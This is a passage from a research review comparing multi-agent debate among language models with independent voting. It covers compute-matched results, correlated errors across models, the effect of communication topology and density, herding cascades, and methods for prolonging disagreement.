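Models can also use extra calls to revise their answers privately. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, had models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reconsider their answers without seeing one another's. These models did as well as or better than debating models, which used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

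Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi report one of the clearer advantages for debate. They capped generation at 960 tokens per question and compared a vote over three samples with a debate between two agents and a moderator. Llama 3.1 8B did better with debate on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. The advantage came from 74 questions on which the three samples all gave different answers. Debate was right on 35% of these and the vote on 16%. When all three samples agreed, the two methods did almost equally well.

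This makes sense, because a vote among three different answers is an arbitrary pick, while debaters and a moderator can compare the reasoning. But more samples might also have produced a majority, and the typical debate on MuSiQue generated more than 400 tokens, compared with at most about 120 for the vote, so the result isn't clear evidence that discussion was the best remedy. On GSM8K, debate lowered the same model's score by more than 22 points. Each debater had 192 tokens for its first solution, compared with 320 for each voter, which may explain part of the drop.

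| Experiment | Equal for both methods | Task | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues, copies of one model | Nine answers | GSM8K | 91.0% | 91.2% |
| | | MMLU (academic subjects) | 76.8% | 76.5% |
| | | CommonsenseQA | 80.6% | 78.3% |
| Ferreira and colleagues, three different models | Nine answers | Average of four tasks | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, Llama 3.1 8B | Ceiling of 960 generated tokens | MuSiQue | 40.3% | 43.7% |
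| | | GSM8K | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, Ministral 3 8B | Ceiling of 960 generated tokens | MuSiQue | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| | | GSM8K | 74.7% | 79.3% |

Debate's win for Ministral on GSM8K is less impressive than it looks, because a single greedy answer from that model scored 90.7%. The sampling temperature was probably too high for arithmetic, which made the vote less accurate.

Debate among different models has a mixed record too. In the experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, 80 teams of three different models did about one point worse when they debated than when a program counted nine independent answers from the same models. Debate was significantly better in one arrangement, leading by 2.8 points on MMLU with groups of five made up of four models and a second copy of the weakest. *HCP-MAD* (2026) describes a staged procedure for different models that scored 54.04% on GPQA,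 a set of graduate-level science questions, and 52.53% when its last stage used only a vote of independent agents. These percentages fit a test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA's hardest subset, in which case the difference is three questions.

With equal compute, voting is usually as good as debate and sometimes better. The comparisons that equalized compute used open models, most of them small, so this result may not hold for the strongest models. They also used questions with definite answers that a program can count.

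### Shared errors without contact

Cutting the links between models stops them from copying each other's errors, but it doesn't affect errors they have in common from the start.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. Among the 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they picked at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

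Random picking is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone, so the differences between pairs of models are more informative. After Kim and colleagues controlled for accuracy and other features, two models from the same developer shared more errors, by 6.6 points on the HuggingFace leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their developers and architectures were different. Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of this, because two accurate models may agree on the true answer and both be marked wrong. If the rest of the trend is real, models become less useful as checks on one another as they improve.

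Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The models averaged 74.6%, so the vote would still help a user who didn't know which model to trust, but a user who knew which was best would get more right answers by using it alone.

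On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the group "knows" the answers, although no vote can recover them. The figure is weak evidence of such knowledge, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7% of questions.

Manrique and colleagues also found that models resembled others of similar ability more than others from the same developer. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. This doesn't contradict the developer effect that Kim and colleagues found, because Manrique and colleagues' measure counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, so accurate models will necessarily appear similar.

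### How many independent estimates is a group worth?

Forecasts are easier to analyse than votes, because a program can average them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the three pairs. It was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Spiro cites typical values between 0.1 and 0.3 for human forecasters.

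The effective number of independent estimates expresses such a correlation as a group size. Suppose n estimates each have variance σ², and the errors of every pair have correlation r. The variance of their average is

(nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²) / n² = σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of k independent estimates would have variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

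Batra and colleagues used the same formula for three debaters. For Spiro's three models it gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent models. Averaging the three gives a standard deviation only 8% lower than that of a single model, compared with 42% lower for three independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, three forecasters would be equivalent to 2.1 independent ones. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so even a thousand models with a correlation of 0.77 would be equivalent to no more than 1.3 independent ones. The same calculation gives about 2.2 effective votes for the panel of nine model judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026).

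The models' errors can be highly correlated even if the models reason differently. Two forecasters who answer 50% to every question have identical errors, because the outcome is part of the error. Some of the 0.77 correlation must come from events that nobody could foresee. But the human forecasters on Metaculus, the source of Spiro's questions, had a mean squared error of 0.084, about half that of the best model, so some of the models' shared error was avoidable. The human forecasters could follow the news while a question was open, whereas the models received only its title and background.

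The formula also covers only the variance of an average. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging their estimates does not remove a bias they share.

The effective number is only a rough guide to a vote's accuracy. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that the accuracy of a large vote among samples from one model approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. For example, a model might always be right on half of a test's two-option questions and right 60% of the time on the others. Its average accuracy would be 80%, and the correlation between two samples' correctness would be 0.25, so the effective number could never exceed four. Yet a large enough vote would get every question right, while five independent voters with 80% accuracy would reach only 94%.

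Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model is always right on the easier half but right only 40% of the time on the harder half. A large vote will get all the harder questions wrong, so its accuracy will be 50%, compared with 70% for a single sample. Voting can do better on questions with many possible answers. A right answer that appears in 40% of samples still wins if the wrong answers are scattered over many values, but loses if they are all the same. The correlation between samples in whether they are right is the same in both cases.

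### What separation preserves

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much of a model's error varies from sample to sample. They collected about 2.5 million answers to Fermi problems from 15 open models. These problems ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to know exactly. They measured each error as the number of powers of ten between the estimate and the true value, then split it into the model's average error on that question and a remainder specific to the sample.

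Apart from the average error on each question, which all of a model's samples share, the errors of separate samples were practically uncorrelated, so the samples were independent in that sense. But the shared error accounted for 91% of the variance for the typical model, so combining 30 samples reduced the error by only 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the samples had also been unbiased on each question. By the formula above, 30 samples from one model were equivalent to 1.1 independent estimates, and 30 from different models were equivalent to 1.65.

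Three rounds of debate among five copies reduced the spread of their estimates by 93% but didn't change the error they shared. The total error fell slightly, but it fell at least as much when models revised alone. Losing the variety did little harm because it had done little to make the groups more accurate. More variety of the same kind didn't help either. Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 made the estimates more than four times as spread out but changed the error of groups of ten by about 1% at most.

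Cutting links can thus preserve the differences the models already have, but it can't create a different understanding of the question. Instructions haven't reliably created one either. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that assigning voters different strategies for competition mathematics, such as working backwards or trying small cases first, did not improve the vote. In the experiment by Ferreira and colleagues, giving debaters strongly contrasting personas lowered average accuracy from 84.4% to 81.9%. Three nearly identical personas lowered it even more, so the variety didn't cause the drop. The small models apparently answered less well when they had to adopt a persona.

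### When does mixing models beat resampling the best one?

Different models are a more promising source of variety, but adding them usually means adding weaker ones. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time, two others are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote of the three is right only 79% of the time. The vote helps when the best model is wrong and the other two are both right, and it hurts when the best model is right and the other two are both wrong. For the vote to beat the best model, the first case must be more common than the second, which in this example would require the two weaker models to each be right more than 75% of the time.

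Resampling the best model avoids this dilution. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared resampling with mixing different models, using another model to combine six responses into a final one. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares responses with those of GPT-4, the strongest model alone had a win rate of 53.1%. Combining one response from each of six models raised this to 59.1%, and combining six responses from the strongest model raised it to 65.7%. Another experiment used three models that specialised in general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Even on a combined test in which each model was the best at one part, only two mixtures beat resampling, by 0.17 and 0.35 points.

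The estimates that Fortuna and Bertalanič collected show a similar pattern. A mixture of five models with similar accuracy had an error 6.6% lower than the average error of five groups that each used only one of the models, but it was not measurably better than resampling the best of the five. None of the 4,928 mixtures they formed was significantly better than resampling the most accurate of all 15 models. Among mixtures of five, the members' average accuracy predicted the group's error almost perfectly, and the correlation between their errors hardly mattered.

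However, when the best model's most common answer is wrong, resampling that model doesn't help, and the right answer has to come from another model. Ferreira and colleagues found that a vote over several models sometimes beat the best member's single answer by more than ten points, mostly among weak and middling models on tests of knowledge. This is a good reason to pool such models, but it doesn't show that the pool would beat nine samples from its best member.

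Mixing models helps most clearly when a developer can learn which ones to trust. *Best-of-∞* (2025) presents a method for weighting each model's vote. The weighted votes beat both equal votes and the best single model on every benchmark it tested. A weak model can improve such a group if it is right where the stronger ones fail, but finding the weights requires questions with known answers. The rule for combining outputs may matter as much as the choice of models. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) points out that Li and colleagues always had a model merge the responses, and suggests that the value of a mixture depends on how well the system can pick the best response. If the system can't do this and one model is clearly the most accurate, resampling that model is safer. A mixture is preferable if the leading models are about equally good and fail on different questions, or if nobody knows which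 is best.

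## Does debate improve when each model sees fewer of the others?

Many partly connected arrangements lie between a debate in which every model reads all the others and a vote without any contact. Li and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of them in 2024, in the paper that applied the density measure to language models. They arranged six copies of a model so that each read five, four, three or two of the others, for densities of 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. At the lowest density, the agents form a ring. For each question, they sampled the first answers once and reused them in all four networks, so any difference between networks had to arise during the discussion.

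The agents worked on algebra problems from MATH, grade-school math problems from GSM8K, and questions about images from MathVista. In two other tasks, they predicted which of two chatbot dialogues a person had judged more helpful or less harmful.

| Task and model | Vote, no discussion | Density 1 | Density 0.8 | Density 0.6 | Density 0.4 | Input tokens saved at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
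| MATH algebra, GPT-3.5 | 60.0% | 64.0% | 67.5% | 63.0% | 66.0% | 42% |
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.5% | 86.5% | 84.5% | 44% |
| MathVista, GPT-4o | 53.0% | 58.2% | 57.8% | 55.4% | 59.4% | 33% |
| Helpfulness, GPT-3.5 | 57.0% | 58.5% | 59.0% | 57.0% | 59.0% | 50% |
| Helpfulness, Mistral 7B | 62.6% | 65.5% | 65.6% | 64.6% | 66.6% | 54% |
| Harmlessness, GPT-3.5 | 67.0% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 67.5% | 68.5% | 53% |
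| Harmlessness, Mistral 7B | 60.0% | 60.7% | 62.2% | 60.4% | 61.7% | 52% |

The cost savings are large and consistent, but the accuracy gain is doubtful. The ring beat the full network in six of the seven rows, by at most two points, and tied in the other. The GPT experiments used only 100 questions each, and the reported margins are mostly between one and two points. If missing links protected the agents, accuracy should rise steadily as density falls. It didn't in any row, and at a density of 0.6 it was lower than the full network's in five.

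Two smaller tests on GSM8K gave similar results. With four agents, the ring scored 82.7% and the full network 81.7%, with margins of error of about a point. When each of six agents saw each of the others' solutions with probability 0.4, accuracy was 84.0%, compared with 84.5% for the full network, and input costs fell by 47%. Removing links from these debates saved money without a measurable loss of accuracy.

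### What passes along a link

Li and colleagues looked for an explanation by giving an agent two to five prepared solutions to a question and sampling its answer 100 times. Reading more solutions made a right answer more likely when most of them were right and less likely when most were wrong.

An agent that simply followed the majority would behave this way. If each solution is independently right with probability 0.6, the majority of three is right 64.8% of the time and the majority of five 68.3%. If the probability is 0.4, the figures are 35.2% and 31.7%. Reading fewer solutions should therefore help on questions that most agents get wrong and hurt on questions that most get right. Li and colleagues tested only three questions, too few to tell which effect is larger on a whole benchmark.

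Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, measured both effects by planting answers. Six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles answered questions from MMLU. On 500 questions that the group had answered correctly, the researchers made one agent give a wrong answer and checked whether the group's final answer became wrong. On 500 that it had answered wrongly, they gave one agent the right answer and checked whether the group's answer became right. Their measure of a network's sensitivity is

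sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ cᵢ / √dᵢ,

where cᵢ is 1 if changing agent i's answer flips the result and 0 if it doesn't, and dᵢ is the number of links that agent i has. Dividing by √dᵢ gives less weight to well-connected agents.

The researchers removed links at random from the full network until only a chain was left. The chain was up to 19% less sensitive to planted errors than the full network, but the full network was 10.5% more sensitive to planted right answers than the chain. Networks with an intermediate number of links were the most accurate.

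The weighting may understate these effects. The average of 1/√d is 0.45 in a full network of six and 0.80 in a chain. If both percentages are relative changes and all agents are about equally influential, a planted error flips the group's answer only 45% as often in the chain as in the full network, and a planted right answer only 50% as often. Removing links would then block corrections almost as effectively as it blocks errors. Whether this helps depends on how often a lone dissenter is right, which the experiment couldn't measure because the researchers chose the dissenter's answer.

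Shen and colleagues also compared fixed networks of four to six GPT-4o agents on six benchmarks. Average accuracy was 82.2% for the complete network, 84.5% for the chain and 85.3% for a random network, though they reported no margins of error. But the debate procedure of Du and colleagues, in which every agent also reads every other agent, reached 87.5%. The way agents exchange and combine answers thus made more difference than the number of links.

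### Does it matter whom each agent reads?

Shen and colleagues also trained a program to choose the links for each question, which raised the average to 91.4%. A simple random rule may do as well as some similar systems built by other developers. In Shen and colleagues' planting test, networks learned by two earlier methods, AgentPrune and AgentDropout, did no better than random networks of moderate density.

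*Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing which peers each model reads. Eight copies of GPT-4o-mini debated for 14 rounds, and each read exactly two others in every round after the first. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 76.3% with a fixed ring, 76.9% with two new peers drawn at random each round, and 76.3% with links learned by a version of AgentPrune. These differences are negligible, since results for single benchmarks typically varied by one to three points between runs. Neither the ring nor random peers had a consistent advantage in tests that included three other models, among them GPT-5.6 Luna.

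In a ring of eight, an answer needs four rounds to reach the agent on the opposite side, while newly drawn peers usually spread it faster. If slow spread made debates more accurate, the ring should have been more accurate. But 14 rounds leave plenty of time for answers to spread in either network, and there was no fully connected group, so the experiment can't show how density affects accuracy.

Stopping early had a much clearer benefit. After three rounds with random peers, GPT-4o-mini averaged 77.3% and used 12,400 tokens per question instead of 57,400. But stopping early can also lower accuracy. GPT-4.1 scored 91.3% on GSM8K after three rounds and 96.0% after fourteen.

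In *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, Gou and Liu (2026) had six GPT-3.5 agents each read messages from two others for up to three rounds. A program chose which two according to trust, favouring senders that had been reliable, were confident, and disagreed with the reader, and penalising long messages. Gou and Liu ran the experiment with three random seeds on 300 questions from each of three benchmarks.

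| Network | GSM8K | LogiQA (logic) | StrategyQA (commonsense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 82.0% ± 1.2 | 76.8% ± 1.1 | 83.5% ± 1.0 |
| Ring | 80.1% ± 1.1 | 74.3% ± 1.2 | 82.0% ± 0.9 |
| Two random peers | 80.5% ± 1.5 | 74.5% ± 1.4 | 81.8% ± 1.3 |
| Two peers chosen by trust, with a weighted vote | 84.3% ± 0.4 | 78.5% ± 0.6 | 85.4% ± 0.4 |

The ring did worse than the full network on all three benchmarks. Li and colleagues had found that the two did equally well on GSM8K with the same number of agents and a model from the same family, so the effect of a ring may depend on details such as the prompt.

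The trust-based system beat the full network while using about 70% fewer tokens, but having fewer links is only one possible reason. A checking program or another model helps update the trust scores, which also weight the final vote. The other groups had no such information. When Gou and Liu removed the trust weights, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 81.5%, slightly below the full network's. Knowing which agents to trust seems to have helped more than having fewer links.

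### When the group depends on one agent

A star network has few links but gives its hub a lot of influence. Li and colleagues built one from five copies of Mistral 7B and one of GPT-3.5, the better model on their harmlessness task. The group was right 67.0% of the time with GPT-3.5 at the hub and 65.8% with it at the edge, because from the edge its answers took two rounds to reach most of the other models and lost some of their effect on the way.

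Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had groups of seven agents judge whether 448 claims checked by the website Snopes were true. A central agent made the final decision, and the other agents were a mixture of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. Accuracy was 82% when the central agent ran GPT-4o and 77% when it ran GPT-3.5 with a similar mixture. The central agent also agreed more often with agents running its own model. When it ran GPT-4o, it agreed with other GPT-4o agents 87% of the time and with GPT-3.5 agents 74% of the time. Han and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards similar reasoning, but copies of one model would tend to agree even if they never communicated.

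Sparse networks without a hub can have weak points too. When Shen and colleagues planted hostile instructions in one agent, accuracy in chains and trees fell by up to 11.8%, although the chain had resisted ordinary errors well. Messages in a chain have only one route, which may pass through the compromised agent.

Han and colleagues also varied density in groups without a hub, giving each agent two to six neighbours and up to ten rounds. In most conditions, a formula combined the agents' answers according to their stated confidence. In the condition closest to ordinary debate, the models revised their answers themselves. Going from two neighbours to six in that condition raised accuracy from 69% to 74% for GPT-3.5, from 71% to 76% for GPT-4o and from 70% to 75% for Llama 3.3 70B. The groups also reached agreement about two rounds sooner. Han and colleagues report only that standard errors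 were below nine points, and these gains are smaller than that. But accuracy rose with each added neighbour in all three models, which would be surprising if the number of neighbours had no effect.

In the conditions that used the formula, GPT-4o groups with more links made a larger share of their mistakes with high confidence. A designer who uses the group's confidence to decide when a person should check the answer might therefore prefer a sparser group, even if it is wrong slightly more often.

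### Less influence or shorter prompts?

An agent that reads two solutions instead of five is less influenced by its peers, but it also has a shorter prompt. Long prompts can make a model less accurate whatever they contain. The density comparisons by Li and colleagues and by Han and colleagues change both peer influence and prompt length, so the results don't show which is responsible for any change in accuracy.

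Bertalanič and Fortuna included a control that can help separate the influence of peers' answers from the effect of a longer prompt. In one condition, each of ten agents read nine peers' solutions to the same problem. In another, it read solutions to unrelated problems, which fill the prompt without revealing its peers' answers to the current one. The control isn't perfectly neutral, because a sound solution to another problem may still demonstrate a useful calculation or the right format. The researchers also reduced the number of peers from nine to four and two. Agents adopted the most common peer answer in up to 85.5% of cases across the experiments, and conformity was already high with two peers. Removing most of the links may therefore greatly reduce how much agents read but leave much of the social influence in place.

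In *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers*, Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a single message by removing it or shuffling its tokens while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Shuffling preserves the message's length but destroys its argument. For Qwen3-4B, 5.7% of messages changed the receiving model's answer from wrong to right, and 1.2% changed it from right to wrong. For Gemma-3-4B, messages lowered accuracy on average, so the same link can help one model and harm another.

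Gou and Liu provide some evidence that text length is not always the problem. When their agents sent full messages instead of compressed ones, token use rose by 82% and accuracy on GSM8K rose by 0.2 points. Wang and colleagues avoided the difficulty by fixing the number of messages, so they could study only whom an agent reads. To isolate density, an experiment would have to vary the number of relevant solutions and fill the remaining space with unrelated ones.

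### Why faster or slower agreement proves little

Some models may drift towards an answer whatever the network. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters revised the probability they gave to a claim after reading a peer's. For each of 73,080 exchanges, the peer's influence was

influence = (new probability − old probability) / (peer's probability − old probability).

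If an agent at 0.3 reads a peer's 0.5 and moves to 0.4, the influence is 0.5. If it drops to 0.25, the influence is −0.25, which averaging cannot produce. Models sometimes moved away from their peers, and sometimes moved past them to a more extreme view.

Dhayalkar then used the measured behaviour to simulate populations of up to 10,000 agents. The networks differed in algebraic connectivity, a number that determines how fast a group converges if its members only average their opinions. For six agents, it is 6 in a fully connected network and 1 in a ring. Algebraic connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the outcome. For four of the eight models, populations became confident in false claims on every network.

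A small bias is enough to cause this. If every exchange raises the group's average belief by 0.01, a group that starts at 0.3 will be certain after 70 exchanges, whether or not the claim is true. Rearranging the links doesn't remove the bias. However, the result may not apply to debates about mathematics, since these agents exchanged opinions instead of worked solutions, and all the models were small.

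Experiments on conventions show most clearly that how quickly models agree is separate from how accurate they are. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that scored points whenever two of them chose the same word. Some populations took twelve times as long to agree when each agent was linked to four others as when any two agents could meet. With 10,000 agents based on GPT-4o, fully connected populations always settled on "she" over "he", while 95% of those with four links per agent settled on "he". Neither word is correct, so the slower populations weren't more accurate.

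### Popularity that everyone can see

A running count of votes connects each agent to every agent that answered before it, even if they never exchange messages. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, studied such counts with a design borrowed from Music Lab, an experiment where people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. They used 13 models and 48 newly generated songs, presented as titles and lyrics. The agents took turns picking four titles, reading the lyrics and deciding which of the four to recommend.

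For each model, one population of 1,440 agents saw no information about earlier choices. Eight populations of 720 saw how many recommendations each song had, and eight more also saw the titles sorted by that number. The isolated population's recommendations measured each song's own appeal.

Early choices had a lasting effect. For 12 of the 13 models, when counts were visible, a song's share of the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted its later popularity better than its appeal did. This held for all 13 when the titles were also sorted. By a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the gap between these populations' recommendations and those of the isolated population was about nine times as large as the gap among people in Music Lab with counts alone, and four times as large with sorting.

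People also corrected themselves more reliably than the models did. In 15 of the 16 Music Lab populations that could see download counts, popularity matched the songs' own appeal better in the second half than in the first. With unsorted counts, the average correlation between popularity and appeal rose from 0.633 to 0.773. Among the models, the match sometimes improved and sometimes worsened, and the average change was close to zero when titles were sorted. More capable models were less susceptible, and GPT-5 departed from independent judgement about as much as people did with sorted titles.

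The human benchmark is rough because people listened to the songs, chose how many to try and downloaded the ones they liked, while the models read lyrics and had to pick exactly four. Hashemi and colleagues note that only a matched experiment on people could rule out these differences as the explanation.

The mechanism still resembles the one in Zollman's model. A song that nobody picks can't receive a recommendation, just as a method that nobody uses produces no results, so an unlucky start can keep a good option from being properly tested. When agents could read 12 songs instead of four, the populations departed less from independent judgement. A debate's designer can reduce this risk by hiding the vote count until each agent has examined the alternatives.

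### Does any experiment show the Zollman pattern?

If Zollman's result carried over to debate, groups with fewer links between models would agree more slowly, keep rival answers for longer and end up more accurate, with the largest gains on hard questions. None of these experiments shows all four effects.

Li and colleagues come closest. Their sparse groups took more rounds to become unanimous and were slightly more accurate on most tasks. The ring had no advantage on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, and led by 0.5 to 2 points on the others. These differences are in the expected direction but small, and the tasks differ in much more than difficulty.

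When Han and colleagues used GPT-3.5 without a formula, the sparse groups disagreed for longer but were less accurate. An average of 55% of agents sided with the majority when each had two neighbours, compared with 66% in the full network. Gou and Liu's results also don't fit the pattern. Their ring lost the most on LogiQA, the benchmark with the lowest scores, and their trust-based groups settled disagreements faster than the full network there and were more accurate.

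*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, a review of network research by Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026), warns that a finding established for one kind of task may be untested for another. The warning applies here because Zollman's scientists keep receiving new results as long as someone tests the better method, while the models in these debates received no new results.

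## Can disagreement be kept up for a while and then allowed to end?

A sparse network prolongs disagreement by slowing the spread of results, but other methods can prolong it without removing any links. In *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, Smaldino, Moser and colleagues reviewed models of group problem solving from several disciplines and concluded that any mechanism that prolongs transient diversity improves the solution the group finally agrees on. As in Zollman's simulations, the group also takes longer to reach agreement.

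### Ways to prolong disagreement

Varied starting points and search methods give a group more options. Intermittent contact, copying errors and reluctance to switch keep the group from dropping those options too soon. In simulations that Smaldino and colleagues cite, groups found better solutions when their members copied imperfectly, even if each digit of a solution had only a 50% chance of being copied. An agent that copies part of a better solution and keeps part of its own may create a combination that nobody has tried.

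| Mechanism | Why disagreement lasts longer | Closest counterpart among language models |
|---|---|---|
| Varied starting points | The group begins with more options | Sample many answers and start the debate from a varied selection |
| Varied search methods | Members look in different places | Use different models, tools or instructions |
| Fewer links | News of the leading option travels slowly | Show each model only some of the other answers |
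| Intermittent contact | Members work alone between exchanges | Let models work for several rounds before they read one another |
| Noise in copying | Copies differ from the original | Pass on partial solutions or rough summaries |
| Reluctance to switch | Members keep an option until a rival is clearly better | Tell models to keep an answer until they find a specific error in it |

The benefits of sparse connections and extreme initial beliefs don't simply add up. In Zollman's model, agents with extreme initial beliefs did best when fully connected, because their stubbornness already kept both methods in use.

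The models behind the principle all assume that members can compare the quality of solutions and that the problem is too hard for one member to solve alone. They also assume that members agree on which known solution is best and would adopt it, and that they have the same goals and share what they find. These assumptions fit copies of a language model that search a map for the highest payoff. Copies that debate a question usually share a goal, but they can't see which answer is best, or they would have nothing to debate. Keeping a right answer under discussion therefore helps only if the agents can recognise it. The assumptions fit opponents in an oversight debate even less well, because those opponents don't share a goal.

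Initial diversity also has to come out in the discussion to affect the result. Smaldino and colleagues describe an experiment in which groups of students had to elect the best of several candidates. Members of each group knew different facts about the candidates, but this did not change who won, because they mostly discussed what they all already knew.

### What each method would cost a real community

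In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) consider which of these mechanisms scientists could and should adopt. They start with the occasional exploration that Kummerfeld and Zollman modelled, which works well for a single decision-maker. A community could imitate this by assigning a few laboratories to unpopular theories, but scientists choose their own topics, depend on specialised equipment, and risk their careers if they work on something that will probably fail. Wu and O'Connor therefore recommend that funding bodies reserve some money for less promising theories and protect the laboratories that pursue them. Where experts disagree about what is promising, funders could award some grants by lottery.

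They advise against restricting communication as a general policy, partly for the reasons that Rosenstock and colleagues gave and partly because it can leave a community permanently divided. But temporary isolation is sometimes worthwhile. Four teams in the Event Horizon Telescope project worked separately on an image of a black hole, each with its own method, and compared results only at the end. The similarity of their images was stronger evidence because the teams couldn't have copied one another's mistakes.

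Stubbornness and distrust between groups can also prolong diversity in simulations, but Wu and O'Connor oppose encouraging them. In one model, a dominant group ignores a marginalised group's results and learns less than it otherwise would, while the marginalised group learns more. The injustice far outweighs any gain in diversity. Outsiders can also exploit disagreement that lasts too long. Tobacco companies, for example, funded research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease.

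Several of these difficulties disappear when the researchers are language models. A program can assign one agent to the less popular option, and that agent has no career to risk or laboratory to refit. The designer still has to decide which options deserve further work, and for how long. The right choice depends on the structure of the problem, which researchers at the frontier of a field seldom know. If a poor option may lead to a better one later, as in Derex and Boyd's experiment with remedies, the group should keep working on it even after everyone knows it is worse.

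### Starting a debate from varied answers

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tested two changes to a debate among five copies of a model. One affects which answers the debate starts from, and the other affects how the agents weigh them.

For the first change, a program samples ten answers instead of five and keeps five with as many distinct answers as possible. Suppose that, for the problem of Henry's bike ride, seven of the ten answers are 25, two are 40 and one is 45. The program takes one of each and fills the last two places with any of the rest. A random five would miss the single 45 half the time. If the rare answer is right, this selection makes the debate more likely to start with a right answer.

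However, the common answer is right in this example, and its share falls from 70% to about 54% if the program fills the last two places at random. Agents that only counted answers would then do worse. The proof that varied selection improves results excludes this case by assuming that more distinct starting answers never make success less likely. This assumption is reasonable only if agents can recognise a good answer that few of them gave.

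The selection raised the share of debates that started with at least one right answer from 79% to 91% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% with Llama-3.1-8B. The average number of different answers rose only from 1.45 to 1.61 for Qwen and from 1.92 to 2.32 for Llama. For Qwen, these figures imply that about three-quarters of the added answers were right, surprisingly many for answers that came up so rarely.

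Varying the first answers had a small effect on final accuracy. Averaged over six benchmarks, debates with varied first answers beat a vote by 0.7 points for Qwen and about one point for Llama, but they needed ten first answers, while the vote used five. On MMLU, they scored more than two points below the vote for both models. In ordinary debates, the variety of the first answers explained less than 1% of the variation in how much a debate helped.

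### Weighting answers by confidence

The second change affects the updates. In the model of Choi and colleagues, an agent adds 1 to its count for each answer it reads. Zhu and colleagues have it add the confidence that comes with the answer, a number between 0 and 1. If S is the sum of the agent's counts and p its belief in the right answer, then

new p = (S × p + confidence behind right answers) / (S + confidence behind all answers).

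Suppose an agent with S = 5 and p = 0.6 reads three right answers and two wrong ones. If every answer has the same confidence, p stays at 0.6. If the right answers have a confidence of 0.9 and the wrong ones 0.6, p rises to 5.7/8.9, or 0.64. If those confidences are swapped, p falls to 0.56. The upward drift therefore depends entirely on right answers having higher confidence than wrong ones.

Models are poor at this without training. On hard questions, Qwen stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one in only about 58% of comparisons (chance would give 50%). Zhu and colleagues trained the models with a reward based on log w for a right answer stated with confidence w, and log(1 − w) for a wrong one. This penalizes confident mistakes the most. After training, the figure rose to 75%. They also trained the agents to use one another's confidence when revising their answers.

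| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, average of six benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B, average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Vote on first answers | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate, varied first answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Debate, varied first answers, training without confidence | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Debate, trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Debate, varied first answers and trained confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

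The best comparison for the last row is the training without confidence, since both started from varied answers. The difference is 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama. Debates with trained confidence also beat the vote by 1.5 to 6.2 points on two science tests that were not part of the training. But the vote came from untrained models, so the training may have helped in other ways.

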